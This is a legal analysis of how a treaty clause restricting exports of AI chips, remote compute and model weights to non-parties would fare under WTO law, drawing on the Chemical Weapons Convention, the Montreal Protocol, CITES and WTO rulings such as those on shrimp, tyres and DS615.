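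- that the recipients will use the chemicals only for purposes the Convention allows;
- that nobody will transfer them again;
- their types and quantities;
- their end uses;
- the names and addresses of the end users.

Schedule 2 is the most similar of the three to the sample clause, and it fails De Anzizu's condition of matching restrictions for the same reason. Schedule 1 comes much closer to meeting that condition.

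### The promised review of Schedule 3

The negotiators left open whether to tighten the Schedule 3 rules. In 2002, five years after the Convention took effect, the parties were to "consider the need to establish other measures" on exports to non-parties.

The parties do not seem to have banned exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties. When they reviewed the Convention in 2013, they recalled prohibitions on trade with non-parties only for Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) still describes the offence that parties must put into national law as exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties "without appropriate assurance" about their use. If anything, the parties had loosened the controls before the review of Schedule 3 exports was due, by agreeing in May 2001 on exceptions to the certificate rule.

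Schedule 2 is a better model than Schedule 3 for tightening a rule over time. Its ban began automatically on a date fixed in the treaty, so a country that opposed it would have needed the others' agreement to stop it, whereas under Schedule 3 that agreement was needed to start a ban. An AI treaty that begins with certificates and commits its parties to "consider" stricter rules later will probably still rely on certificates twenty years on.

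### One shipment under the American rules

If a company in Texas wants to sell triethanolamine to a cement maker in Egypt, the main American rule is section 742.18 of the federal trade regulations, titled *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)* in the eCFR.

The company first checks whether Egypt is on the regulations' list of parties. If it were, the company would need neither a licence nor a certificate on chemical weapons grounds. Egypt is not listed, so by default the company needs a licence, which the government will generally refuse.

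The Texan company does not need a licence on chemical weapons grounds if it has an end-use certificate before it ships anything and submits the certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, under the procedure in section 745.2. The cement maker has to obtain the certificate from the Egyptian government, because a promise signed only by the buyer does not count. The Texan company may still need a licence for other reasons, since the United States has separate controls on ingredients for chemical and biological weapons, on suspicious end users and on countries under embargo.

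If the cement maker later wanted to sell some of the chemical to a buyer in another non-party, that resale would also need an American licence, which the government would generally refuse. But if the Texan company had instead sold to a French distributor that resold the chemical to Egypt, the distributor would need no American licence or certificate on chemical weapons grounds. France is a party and has its own duty to obtain a certificate from Egypt, so the American regulators leave the matter to the French. This is sensible, but it makes the American control only as effective as the law in the country that the goods pass through.

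The certificate is also hard to check. The OPCW looks for missing chemicals by comparing the declarations of the exporting and importing parties. Rautenbach and Kumar describe mismatches between parties as a long-standing problem, with causes that include weak national laws, shipments that leave in December and arrive in January, and confusion over units of weight. A non-party such as Egypt owes the OPCW no declarations, so there is normally no second figure to compare for an export there. Egypt has not agreed to OPCW inspections either, so the exporting country is relying on the Egyptian government's word.

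The certificate is still useful because it identifies an end user whom the exporter can investigate and makes a foreign government answerable for a specific quantity of a specific chemical. A similar certificate would be weaker for chips than for triethanolamine, because a cement maker uses up the chemical, whereas a chip works for years and its owner can switch it from weather forecasting to training a frontier model in an afternoon.

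### How many parties have the controls in law

On 31 July 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties, of which 166 had reported some national law to carry it out and 27 had reported none. Only 130 had laws covering all the basic measures that the OPCW expects of every party, including controls on transfers.

The number of parties with a full legal basis for reporting their transfers has grown a good deal:

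| Chemicals | Parties in 2013 | Parties in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 103 | 136 |
| Schedule 2 | 98 | 133 |
| Schedule 3 | 98 | 134 |

These figures show whether a government can count its trade, not whether it has made trade with non-parties illegal. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) has the better measure of that. By July 2024, 138 parties, or 72 per cent, had fully prohibited companies and individuals from breaking the rules on scheduled chemicals, and 12 had done so in part. The other 43 had not, more than 25 years after the Convention took effect. The measure combines the Schedule 1 limits, the Schedule 2 ban and the Schedule 3 certificate, so it can't show how many parties lack any one of them. It also relies on what governments report about themselves.

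The gap is less serious because China, Germany and India, which all have large chemical industries, had the full set of controls. The countries without them included Chad, Haiti and the Bahamas. These countries probably make little thiodiglycol, but a dealer could try to buy it there or ship it through them to a non-party. An AI treaty would face a similar problem. Very few countries make advanced chips, so a handful of good export laws would stop most direct sales to State N. The main problem would be resale from parties that had never passed such a law.

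### The countries outside the Convention

Four states have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel signed it in 1993 but has not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. Israel and Egypt are WTO members, so they are real examples of State N. North Korea is not a WTO member. South Sudan applied to join the WTO in 2017 and would gain the right to complain if it were admitted.

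Taiwan, another WTO member, must also count as a non-party, since the Convention is open only to states and Taiwan can't join. US rules treat it as one. A provision on chemical technology requires a licence for non-parties "except for Israel and Taiwan", and the exception would be pointless if Taiwan counted as a party. The US regulations apply the non-party rules to any destination missing from a list of parties, so officials don't have to decide what a state is and avoid the argument British officials had over CFCs.

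None of these three WTO members seems to have brought a WTO complaint about the Convention's trade rules. This is only slightly reassuring for anyone drafting a similar clause. The commercial stakes are low, because the chemicals with the largest markets are on Schedule 3 and remain available with a certificate. A complaint would also raise awkward questions about why the country had not given up the right to chemical weapons. The defendant would almost certainly invoke the security exception, which makes the outcome harder to predict. State N would have much more to gain from suing over AI chips, and might find it less embarrassing.

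### What parties get in return

The Convention also gives its members trade protections that non-parties don't have. Its preamble records the parties' wish to "promote free trade in chemicals", and Article XI bars them, subject to the rest of the Convention, from maintaining restrictions among themselves that would impede trade in chemicals for industrial, agricultural, medical or other peaceful purposes. It also requires them to review their existing trade regulations to make them consistent with the Convention. In September 2025, the OPCW's Director-General gave the parties a progress report on Article XI, *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025).

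Rautenbach and Kumar consider the promise of free trade consistent with the spirit and purpose of the GATT. This is fair for trade among the parties. But Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the discrimination against non-parties plainer, because it protects a party's peaceful trade but not a non-party's. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, this protection looks like another advantage that only some WTO members receive.

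The Convention's promise to members on trade in chemicals for peaceful uses probably gives a country with a chemical industry more reason to join than the threat of losing supplies of Schedule 2 chemicals. The promise does not guarantee supply, however. Under American rules, a shipment to a party may still need a licence for reasons other than the Convention. An AI treaty could offer members a similar promise on chips for peaceful uses. Governments of chip-making countries might hesitate, because they would give up some of their freedom to refuse a member they did not trust.

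### The three treaties compared

Parties to the three treaties would rely on different parts of the GATT if a non-party complained. New Zealand's 2002 paper quotes the OECD's view that the most relevant general exceptions for the Montreal Protocol are Article XX(b) and XX(g), which the 1987 sub-group also named, and XX(d), on securing compliance with other lawful rules. For CITES, the OECD named at least (b) and (g). It added that CITES permits might count as quantitative restrictions, whether applied to trade with parties or non-parties, but saw little point in speculating further because most WTO members had ratified CITES. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the obvious defence is the security exception, with Article XX(b) as a fallback.

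| Treaty | Restriction on trade with non-parties | Exemption | Likely GATT justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ban on listed chemicals | Non-party that a meeting of the parties finds in full compliance | Article XX(b), perhaps XX(g) |
| CITES | Comparable documents for each shipment, with tighter limits for Appendix I | No general ban, so no country-wide exemption | Article XX(g) or XX(b) |
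| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | Ban | None | Article XXI, perhaps XX(b) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Ban since April 2000 | Weak mixtures and packaged consumer goods | Article XXI, perhaps XX(b) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3 | End-use certificate from the importing government | Exceptions agreed in 2001 | Article XXI, perhaps XX(b) |

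## Testing whether an export ban breaches WTO rules

A party to an AI treaty needs one of those justifications only if its ban breaches a WTO rule. The GATT prohibits export bans on goods, but the WTO agreements contain no equivalent rule for services, so the sample clause could breach WTO law for chips and comply with it for remote compute.

### Chips and export licences

The sample clause does not specify how a party must stop the supply of chips. Suppose a party passes a law requiring a licence to export advanced chips anywhere. Under the law, officials must presume approval when the buyer is in another party and refusal when the buyer is in State N. A lawyer might hope this is safer than a ban, since officials could in theory grant any licence.

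Requiring export licences instead of banning exports outright would probably still breach Article XI:1 of the GATT, which names export licences among the restrictions it prohibits. The WTO's *Article XI General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions*, a guide to past rulings, quotes a 1988 panel that called this wording "comprehensive". That panel ruled on Japan's attempt to stop its companies from selling semiconductors abroad below cost. It found a breach partly because Japan took up to three months to issue some export licences, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. In 1999 a panel on Indian import restrictions held that any discretionary licence requirement is a restriction, because officials may refuse the licence. Article XI:1 covers imports and exports in the same sentence, so the same reasoning should apply to export licences.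 A 1978 panel accepted a European licensing system, but that system issued import certificates automatically within days, whereas licences with a presumption of denial are refused by default.

A party also could not avoid the rules by acting informally. Japan argued in 1988 that its measures were not legally binding because its trade ministry had only made requests to companies. The panel replied that the companies had enough reason to comply and that the system depended on government action, so the measures differed from formal controls only in form. The same reasoning would apply to a government that pressed its two or three chip designers to drop their customers in State N.

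State N would not have to prove lost sales. A 1984 panel presumed that quantitative restrictions do harm, because they raise transaction costs and create uncertainty that can affect investment plans. Jaffe adds that if a law requires officials to breach the GATT, a country can challenge it "as such" before they have refused any licences. He thinks a regular policy of denial could be enough for such a challenge.

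Rulings on raw materials also support a finding of breach. In November 2022 a panel found that Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore breached Article XI:1, and rejected Indonesia's defence under the exception for critical shortages. The ban applied to every foreign buyer, so the panel did not need to find discrimination. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, when the WTO's Appellate Body had no members to hear the case.

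The panel in *China – Raw Materials*, whose report the WTO adopted in 2012, found that Chinese export quotas on bauxite, coke and other minerals breached the same article. It also objected to China's licences, because officials could demand an unspecified number of "other" documents from applicants. The Appellate Body later declared that the licensing findings had no legal effect, because the complainants had not set out those claims clearly enough, but it did not reject the reasoning. Under that reasoning, a licence that only carries out a restriction justified elsewhere in the GATT is lawful if it adds no restriction of its own. A party with a good defence for its chip ban could therefore still lose if it gave its licensing officers undefined discretion.

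### Discrimination in the licensing rules

The most-favoured-nation rule covers "all rules and formalities in connection with" exports, so it applies to a presumption of approval that State N does not get.

The party has two possible replies. The first is that the products are not alike. Shang and Du suggest in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* that some AI sanctions might not discriminate, because consumers may see an AI product that undermines fundamental rights as different from one that doesn't. This argument could work for an import ban on surveillance software, but a chip is the same product whoever orders it.

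The other reply is that State N need only join the treaty. In its 2014 ruling on European restrictions on seal products, the Appellate Body found that Article I:1 permits some conditions on an advantage, but not conditions that worsen one member's competitive opportunities compared with another's. That case concerned imports, but if the same test applies to exports, requiring State N to join a treaty would probably fail it, because companies in State N would lose access to chips that their competitors could still buy. A condition based on what State N does about dangerous training runs, regardless of whether it has joined the treaty, would be easier to defend, but the ban would still breach Article XI:1.

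Under Article XIII:1 a party must restrict exports to all third countries "similarly". A licence that officials normally grant is a different restriction from one they normally refuse, though a party might argue that it treats countries similarly because every buyer needs a licence. The article would matter most if Article XI:1 did not prohibit the restriction, for example because the party had shown a critical shortage of chips. The party would still have to ration chips fairly among foreign buyers.

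A treaty requirement does not prevent a ban from breaching WTO rules either. Under a 2012 decision, WTO members must notify the organisation of all their quantitative restrictions and name the WTO provision that justifies each one. WTO guidance, which Jaffe quotes, applies this to restrictions that members adopt under other treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol and CITES. Hong Kong followed this procedure when it notified its HFC ban and cited Article XX(b). It would not have needed to cite a justification if membership of a treaty were enough to make a restriction lawful.

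### China's complaint about American chip controls

State N's case would resemble DS615, a WTO dispute that China has already started. On 12 December 2022 China asked the United States for consultations, the formal first step in such a dispute. The WTO circulated the request three days later as *Solicitud de celebración de consultas presentada por China* (2022).

China mainly challenged a rule that the US Commerce Department had issued that October. The rule restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment. It also limited what American citizens and companies could do for Chinese chipmakers, and covered some goods made outside the United States with American technology. China also challenged the underlying export control law and the US government's list of restricted foreign companies. It revised or extended the complaint in February 2023, September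 2023 and January 2025. In the January 2025 addition, China objected that American officials were to presume approval for exports to countries other than China.

Jaffe sets out seven claims:

| Provision | China's claim |
|---|---|
| GATT Article I:1 | Exports to China face worse rules and formalities than exports to other members |
| GATT Article XI:1 | The controls restrict exports to China |
| GATT Article X:1 | The United States told certain chip companies to apply for licences before it had published the requirement |
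| GATT Article X:3 | It does not administer the controls uniformly, impartially and reasonably |
| Article 2 of the agreement on investment measures | The controls are investment measures that breach GATT Article XI |
| TRIPS Article 28 | The controls stop patent owners from transferring or licensing their patents |
| GATS Article VI | The United States administers its limits on Americans' services unfairly and offers no proper review |

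The claims under Article X concern procedure, and parties to an AI treaty could avoid them fairly easily by publishing their rules before applying them. The claims under Articles I and XI would apply to almost any version of the sample clause.

The United States agreed to talks in January 2023 but said that the WTO's dispute system could not review or settle questions of national security. It relied on the security exceptions in the GATT, GATS and TRIPS. The American ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), repeated this position in a February letter allowing Taiwan to join the talks because its companies earned 26 per cent of world semiconductor revenue. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the United States refused Russia's request to join because of the invasion of Ukraine.

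Three years after the request, when Jaffe completed his article, the two sides had not settled and no panel had begun work. DS615 therefore shows how a country in State N's position would frame its case, but provides no ruling on whether that case is sound.

Kanth (2022) reported in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* that China also complained that the American controls had no basis in multilateral export control agreements. China contrasted the roughly 2,800 items on the American control list with the 1,800 or so covered by international regimes. An AI treaty would supply a multilateral basis, so this objection would lose much of its political force. The legal claims would remain, because Articles I and XI make no exception for bans agreed by several countries.

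### How certain is the breach?

Most writers on the subject expect controls like these to conflict with WTO rules unless an exception applies. Shang and Du think that export sanctions related to AI could at first sight breach Articles I and XI. Aaronson (2025) writes in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that controls on advanced chips could violate the norm of non-discrimination. Jaffe agrees that the American controls seem to conflict with both articles, but calls the question close because in nearly eighty years nobody has obtained a ruling that a security export control breaches either one.

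His oldest evidence is a complaint that Czechoslovakia brought against the United States in 1949. The United States required licences for exports to some European countries, particularly in the east, but not to others. Czechoslovakia argued that Article I required the same formalities for every country, and added a claim under Article XIII. The United States replied that Article I did not require uniform formalities for restrictions imposed for security reasons. Pakistan's delegate doubted that a founder of the GATT would have violated such a fundamental article. Cuba's delegate thought the question needed no answer because the security exception overrode Article I. The Canadian chairman declined to put the Article I question to the meeting, which then rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1.

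The vote shows that governments had little sympathy for Czechoslovakia, but it is hardly any help in interpreting Article I, because the members chose not to decide whether the licences breached it. Cuba's argument, which prevailed, even suggests that a breach was possible, since an exception can override a rule only where the rule would otherwise apply.

Jaffe also cites *China – Rare Earths*, decided in 2014, in which the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum without invoking Article I. Jaffe takes the omission as a sign that governments do not consider Article I suitable for challenging export controls. A simpler explanation is that China's limits applied to exports to every country, so the complainants had no discrimination between foreign buyers to complain about.

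The same complainants objected to China's rules on which companies could export, such as minimum capital requirements, but did not argue that those rules breached Article XI. Jaffe infers that they may not have thought Article XI covered licences unrelated to quotas. But they did not need that more difficult argument, because they won on the specific promises China had made about the right to trade when it joined the WTO.

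South Korea took the broader view of Article XI in its 2019 complaint against Japan, DS590. Japan had tightened its controls on exports of three products and related technology to South Korea, and no longer let one licence cover many shipments. South Korea alleged breaches of Articles I and XI, although Japan had set no quota. It withdrew the complaint in March 2023, so there was no ruling. Jaffe acknowledges that the case is evidence against a narrow reading of "export licences".

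The lack of rulings is weak evidence of what WTO rules allow. In 1983 the European Community defended some old French import quotas partly by arguing that Hong Kong had never formally challenged them. The panel held that years without a complaint did not amount to tacit acceptance and did not change members' obligations. Export bans are also common. A commentary on the raw-materials case, *China–Raw Materials*, counted at least 33 countries with some form of ban on log or timber exports in 2012, and most of the bans were decades old. Few of them have led to a WTO complaint. Governments have even more reason to avoid litigating over security controls, since nearly all of them have their own.

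Jaffe's best textual argument is that the drafters meant "export licences" in Article XI:1 to cover only licences that share out a quota. But the article prohibits restrictions "whether made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures", which lists licences separately from quotas and also includes other measures. He cites the 1988 Japanese case to support his narrow reading, although Japan's system set a price floor and the panel objected to delays in issuing licences. The structure of the GATT also weakens his argument. The security exception in Article XXI expressly covers traffic in arms, which it would hardly need to do if restrictions on arms exports already fell outside Articles I and XI.

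Jaffe is right that no precedent settles the question, but the text and the most similar rulings favour State N. A party to the AI treaty should therefore expect to lose this stage of the case.

### Remote compute

For remote compute, State N would have to rely on the GATS, which applies to services supplied from one member's territory into another's. That describes cloud computing well, but the agreement's main duties protect foreign sellers.

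Under Article II, the GATS version of most-favoured-nation treatment, a member must treat the "services and service suppliers" of every other member at least as well as it treats those of any other country. Here the supplier is the party's own cloud company, and the developer in State N is a customer. Article II does not plainly oblige a government to let its own companies sell abroad, and the GATS has no counterpart to the GATT's words "destined for".

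Market access has the same limitation. Each WTO member has a schedule listing the service sectors it has agreed to open. In those sectors, Article XVI prohibits certain limits, such as caps on the number of suppliers, unless the member has written them into its schedule. In 2005 Antigua won a complaint about American laws against online gambling because the Appellate Body treated a ban on remote supply as a quota of zero. But Antigua's companies wanted to sell to Americans, whereas State N's developers want to buy services from a party's companies. A party that opens its market in computer services does not promise that its own companies will serve foreigners.

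Shang and Du think AI sanctions on services might at first sight breach Articles II and XVI of the GATS, but they consider import and export restrictions together, and the argument is much easier to make for imports. China did not claim a breach of either article in DS615, where its only GATS claim is about how the United States administers its rules on Americans' services.

State N would have a better case if the clause hurt its own service companies. Suppose a cloud company from State N rents servers in a party's territory and resells the computing time to customers in several countries. If the party cuts off this company but lets a competitor from another party continue, it treats State N's supplier worse, which Article II prohibits. A company from State N that owns a data centre in a party's territory would have a weaker claim, because the ban on serving non-parties would apply to every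 data centre there, although it would do the most damage to one whose customers were mostly in State N.

WTO members could list exemptions from Article II of the GATS only when the agreement took effect or when they joined the WTO, so a party that wants a new exemption now needs a waiver.

### Model weights

If a company ships a drive containing a model's weights to State N, the drive is a good and the GATT applies. If a developer in State N downloads the same weights, it is unclear whether WTO law treats them as a good or a service. WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but they did not decide this question.

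The argument for calling the download a good is that the buyer ends up with the same file as on a drive. If the GATT applied only to the drive, a government could avoid Article XI:1 by banning the download. In a dispute over American aircraft subsidies, a panel held that patents and rights over data could not be "goods" because they are intangible, but Shang and Du note that this ruling no longer stood after the appeal. The dispute does not settle whether model weights are goods. It concerned the WTO's subsidies agreement, which uses the phrase "goods or services", so adjudicators did not have to choose between the two.

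There is also authority for treating a model download as a service. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitments on distributing sound recordings covered music sent over the internet. If downloading a song involves a distribution service, downloading a model may involve one too. State N would then have the same problem as with remote compute, because it would be complaining as a buyer.

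Companies usually supply weights under a licence, so State N might bring a claim under TRIPS. The closest example is China's patent claim in DS615, which relies on the right of patent owners to conclude licensing contracts under Article 28. If a panel accepted that claim, many technology controls would be open to challenge. But the claim does not fit weights well, because developers are more likely to protect them as trade secrets than to patent them, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers numbers that a training process produced. TRIPS also protects the nationals of other members, so if the weights belong to a company in the party that bans their export, State N has no obvious national whose rights the ban infringes.

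### Findings on the sample clause

| Item | Finding | State N's best claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Probable breach | GATT Article XI:1, supported by I:1 and XIII:1 | No panel has applied these articles to a security export control |
| Remote compute | Possible breach | GATS Article II, if the ban hurts State N's own service suppliers | The GATS does not clearly protect foreign customers |
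| Model weights sent over a network | Unclear | GATT Article XI:1, if a panel treats the file as a good | WTO members have not agreed how to classify downloads |

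## Justifying the ban as protection of life or resources

A party whose chip ban breaches the GATT can still defend it under the general exceptions in Article XX, but few WTO members have done so successfully. France did so with its ban on asbestos, and the United States did so on its second attempt with a restriction on shrimp imports. The sample clause would probably fail as written because it cuts off State N for being outside the treaty, whatever State N does about dangerous AI, and not because of the clause's aim.

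### The two steps of Article XX

A panel first asks whether the measure fits one of the ten aims listed in Article XX. If so, it turns to the chapeau, which forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade. At this second step the panel looks at how the member applies the measure, including its exemptions and procedures. Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, the EU's ban on seal products and the EU's limits on palm oil fuels all passed the first step and failed the second.

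The paragraphs most relevant to non-party trade clauses are (b), on protecting life and health; (g), on conserving resources; and (d), on enforcing other laws. Shang and Du also consider the exception for public morals, which might suit sanctions against a government that uses AI for repression. A treaty meant to prevent mass deaths fits paragraph (b) better.

### Brazil's tyre ban and the test of necessity

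Paragraph (b) covers only measures that are "necessary" to protect life or health, and the case on Brazil's tyres is the best guide to that test. A retreaded tyre is a used tyre with a new tread. It wears out sooner than a new one, so a country that imports retreads accumulates waste tyres faster. In Brazil, piles of waste tyres caught fire and became breeding grounds for mosquitoes that carry dengue. Brazil banned imports of retreads, and the European Communities complained. The WTO Appellate Body applied the necessity test in stages in its 2007 report.

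The analysis began with the importance of the aim. The panel had called protection against dengue and malaria "vital and important in the highest degree", and the Appellate Body saw no error in that. A member may decide how much protection it wants. Brazil wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible, and nobody disputed its right to do so.

The harder question was how much the ban contributed to that aim. The Europeans said the panel should have worked out how many fewer waste tyres there would be. The Appellate Body replied that reasoning without figures can be enough, although figures "would have been very useful". But because a ban restricts trade so severely, it has to be "apt to make a material contribution", and a marginal contribution isn't enough even if the member's goal is zero risk. Brazil argued that buyers would switch to new tyres or to tyres retreaded from Brazilian casings,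 that Brazilian companies had the capacity to do the retreading, and that fewer tyres would therefore become waste, which would mean fewer mosquitoes and fires. The panel had checked these steps against evidence. Brazil also had other policies with the same aim, such as a rule that tyre makers and importers dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones.

The panel then had to weigh this contribution to health against the trade restriction, which was about as severe as possible, and found that the contribution outweighed the restriction.

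The last step was to compare the ban with alternatives. The complaining country has to name them, and the defendant can then answer that they would fall short of its chosen level of protection, or that they would involve prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulty. The Europeans proposed landfill, stockpiling, incineration and recycling. The Appellate Body rejected the first three because they carried health risks, and recycling because it was too expensive to deal with enough tyres. It also rejected policies that Brazil already had, since these complemented the ban and could not replace it.

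Brazil still lost, because of the chapeau. The country had exempted retreads from its partners in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. Brazilian courts were also letting companies import used tyres to retread. The Appellate Body held that the discrimination was unjustifiable because obeying a tribunal had nothing to do with the health risks of waste tyres. By the same reasoning, parties to an AI treaty will have to show that exempting one another from the ban makes people safer, not just that the treaty requires it.

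### Conserving resources and matching limits at home

Paragraph (g) looks easier to satisfy because the measure need only relate to "the conservation of exhaustible natural resources", but the member must also restrict its own production or consumption. Two cases involving China show why this condition is hard for an export ban to meet.

In the raw-materials case, China defended its export quota on a type of bauxite as conservation. It lost because it could not show that the quota worked together with effective limits on domestic production or consumption. In *China – Rare Earths*, its defence looked stronger because it also had quotas on mining and production, but the panel was still unconvinced. Limiting mining conserves a mineral whoever buys it, whereas limiting exports mostly reserves the mineral for domestic buyers and may encourage them to use more. On appeal, the Appellate Body said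 that the burden on foreigners and locals need not be identical, but the domestic restriction must be real and reinforce the restriction on trade.

Paragraph (g) will be little use to an AI treaty. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol could cite the ozone layer as a natural resource, but chips are not one, and it is hard to think of one that the sample clause would conserve. The reasoning in the Chinese cases still matters. China also argued under paragraph (b) that restricting exports of coke and some metals reduced pollution from making them. The panel found no proof that the restrictions contributed materially to that goal, and thought China could have regulated the polluting factories directly. If the parties ban chip exports to State N while their own companies train models without restriction, a panel will probably suspect them of keeping the chips for themselves.

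### Why a treaty duty is not enough

Paragraph (d) permits measures "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that are themselves consistent with the GATT. The Appellate Body has left little room for a party to argue that the AI treaty is such a law and that the ban only secures compliance with it.

In *Mexico – Taxes on Soft Drinks* (2006), Mexico taxed drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar, including American corn syrup. Mexico said the tax was meant to make the United States honour its sugar obligations under the North American Free Trade Agreement. The Appellate Body held that "laws or regulations" means rules in the defendant's own legal system, so paragraph (d) does not let one country enforce another's treaty obligations. State N would have an even stronger case than the United States did, because it has no obligations under the AI treaty to enforce.

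In *India – Solar Cells* (2016), India cited its commitments under climate and environmental agreements to defend a requirement that some solar power developers use Indian-made cells. The Appellate Body accepted that an international rule can support such a defence if it operates as a rule of domestic law, but found that India had not shown that the rules it cited did.

A party could therefore write the AI treaty into its own statutes, but that would not justify the trade ban itself, because a law that breaches the GATT cannot serve as the law being enforced. It might help justify narrower restrictions. Suppose a party caps dangerous training runs by its own companies, and those companies could escape the cap by shipping chips to a subsidiary in State N. A ban on those shipments would help enforce a lawful domestic rule, but a ban on selling to State N's own hospitals and universities would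 not.

### From tuna to shrimp

Countries that banned imports to protect wildlife lost the early cases. In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and crews that set their nets around the dolphins drown many of them. The United States banned tuna from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins, and Mexico complained. In 1991 a GATT panel ruled that paragraphs (b) and (g) did not cover animals outside the importing country's jurisdiction, because otherwise each country could dictate conservation policy to all the others. The panel also objected that Mexican crews could not know their limit until after they had fished, since Mexico's kill rate could not exceed 1.25 times the American fleet's rate over the same period.

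A second panel, in 1994, dropped the strict territorial rule but reached the same result. The American ban could save dolphins only if other governments changed their policies, and the panel thought that a measure designed to force such changes fell outside the exceptions. GATT members never adopted either report, so neither was binding. If the reports' reasoning still applied, non-party trade clauses would be almost impossible to justify under the exceptions.

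In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the Appellate Body departed from the 1994 panel's reasoning. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets unless the nets have a turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body found that the ban fell under paragraph (g) of Article XX. It did not decide whether that paragraph has a territorial limit, because the turtles migrate through American waters, which was a sufficient connection to the United States. It also said that making market access depend on another country's policies, which the 1994 panel had treated as disqualifying, may be a common feature of measures under Article XX.

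The ban failed because of how the United States applied it. Countries had to adopt essentially the American programme, even if a different one would have protected turtles equally well. Shrimp caught with the right device was still banned if it came from an uncertified country. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four complainants. Caribbean and western Atlantic countries had three years to adapt, while other countries had about four months. Governments that were denied a certificate got no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

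The United States kept its statute and changed the guidelines for applying it. Malaysia challenged the result, and lost in 2001.

| Feature | Original measure, failed in 1998 | Revised measure, passed in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for foreign programmes | Essentially the same as the American one | Comparable in effectiveness |
| Turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries | Banned | Admissible by shipment |
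| Negotiation | Serious only with countries in the Americas | Extended to the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia |
| Procedure | No hearing, reasons or appeal | Notice, reasons and a chance to respond |

Malaysia's main objection was about negotiation. The talks had produced a memorandum but no binding treaty. The memorandum was likely to be formalised in 2001, according to Quimbee's student case brief, *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*. According to IATP, an American group that works on farm trade, Malaysia called it absurd that a country could offer to negotiate on its own terms, fail to get an agreement and then impose those terms anyway. The Appellate Body answered that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate were enough. If the United States had needed a concluded agreement, any country in the talks could have vetoed its measure by refusing to sign.

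This answer is very helpful to an AI treaty, because it means State N can't defeat the clause just by staying out. Malaysia's worry was reasonable, though, and the ruling partly addresses it. The measure was lawful only while efforts to reach an agreement continued, and Malaysia could qualify for certification with a programme of its own design.

### Can AI built abroad count as a risk to life at home?

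State N might argue from the tuna cases that what its developers do on its own territory is its own business. This is probably its weakest argument. The dolphins were outside the United States, whereas an AI treaty is meant to protect the parties' own citizens, among others. If a model trained in State N could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, the victims might be anywhere. The parties' link to that harm is at least as direct as the United States' link to turtles that spend part of the year in its waters.

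The sample clause also avoids the 1994 objection. A chip ban could reduce the danger even if State N changed nothing, because its developers would have less computing power, whereas a tuna ban saves dolphins only if foreign crews change their methods. But the treaty is also meant to make State N join. Its negotiators may well say so in public, and State N would quote them. After *Shrimp*, this wouldn't defeat the party's defence, but the party would be wise to base that defence on withholding computing power rather than on pressing State N to join.

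So the aim should pass. The argument would mostly be about contribution and alternatives.

### How much evidence is enough when the harm has not happened?

If no AI system has yet caused the kind of disaster that the treaty is meant to prevent, the party can draw on three strands of WTO case law. In the tyres case, the Appellate Body said that the results of some measures, such as those against climate change, "can only be evaluated with the benefit of time", and that projections or tested hypotheses can be enough to justify a ban. In the asbestos case, it held that a member may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists, which is useful when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. In disputes brought by Malaysia and Indonesia over EU limits on palm oil fuels, panels accepted a risk that nobody can observe in a single shipment, namely that growing oil palms for fuel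 can push other farming into forests elsewhere, which releases carbon. *Biofuelling up*, an article on the two disputes, finds the panels notably receptive to the special character of climate change.

The party would still have to build a chain like Brazil's:

1. A frontier model trained without adequate safeguards could kill large numbers of people.
2. Developers in State N could train such a model if they had the chips.
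3. They could not easily get enough chips, or substitutes, from anyone else.
4. The ban therefore makes the disaster materially less likely.

The first link would attract the most publicity, and the party could support it with tests of what current models can do, records of accidents and near misses, and a scientific panel's opinions. State N might do better to attack the third link. If another non-party sells comparable chips, or smugglers can supply them, the ban may only cause delay and expense. The defence therefore becomes stronger as more chip-making countries join. Delay may still be useful if the parties use the time to develop safeguards, but they would need evidence that they are doing so.

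Asbestos is an imperfect comparison to AI because decades of deaths had established that it was dangerous. Climate change is a better one, but it is supported by measurements and a broad scientific consensus. A panel that deferred to governments on AI would go somewhat further than any previous panel. The existing test would permit this, since it allows qualitative reasoning, but nobody can be confident that a panel would defer.

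State N would then propose alternatives, such as end-use certificates, inspections of its data centres, or a cap on the number of chips in any one place. The party would reply that certificates for chips are hard to check and that it has chosen a very low level of risk. That reply is strong if State N refuses inspectors, but weak if State N offers them the same access that the parties give, because the party would then be rejecting a safeguard it relies on at home.

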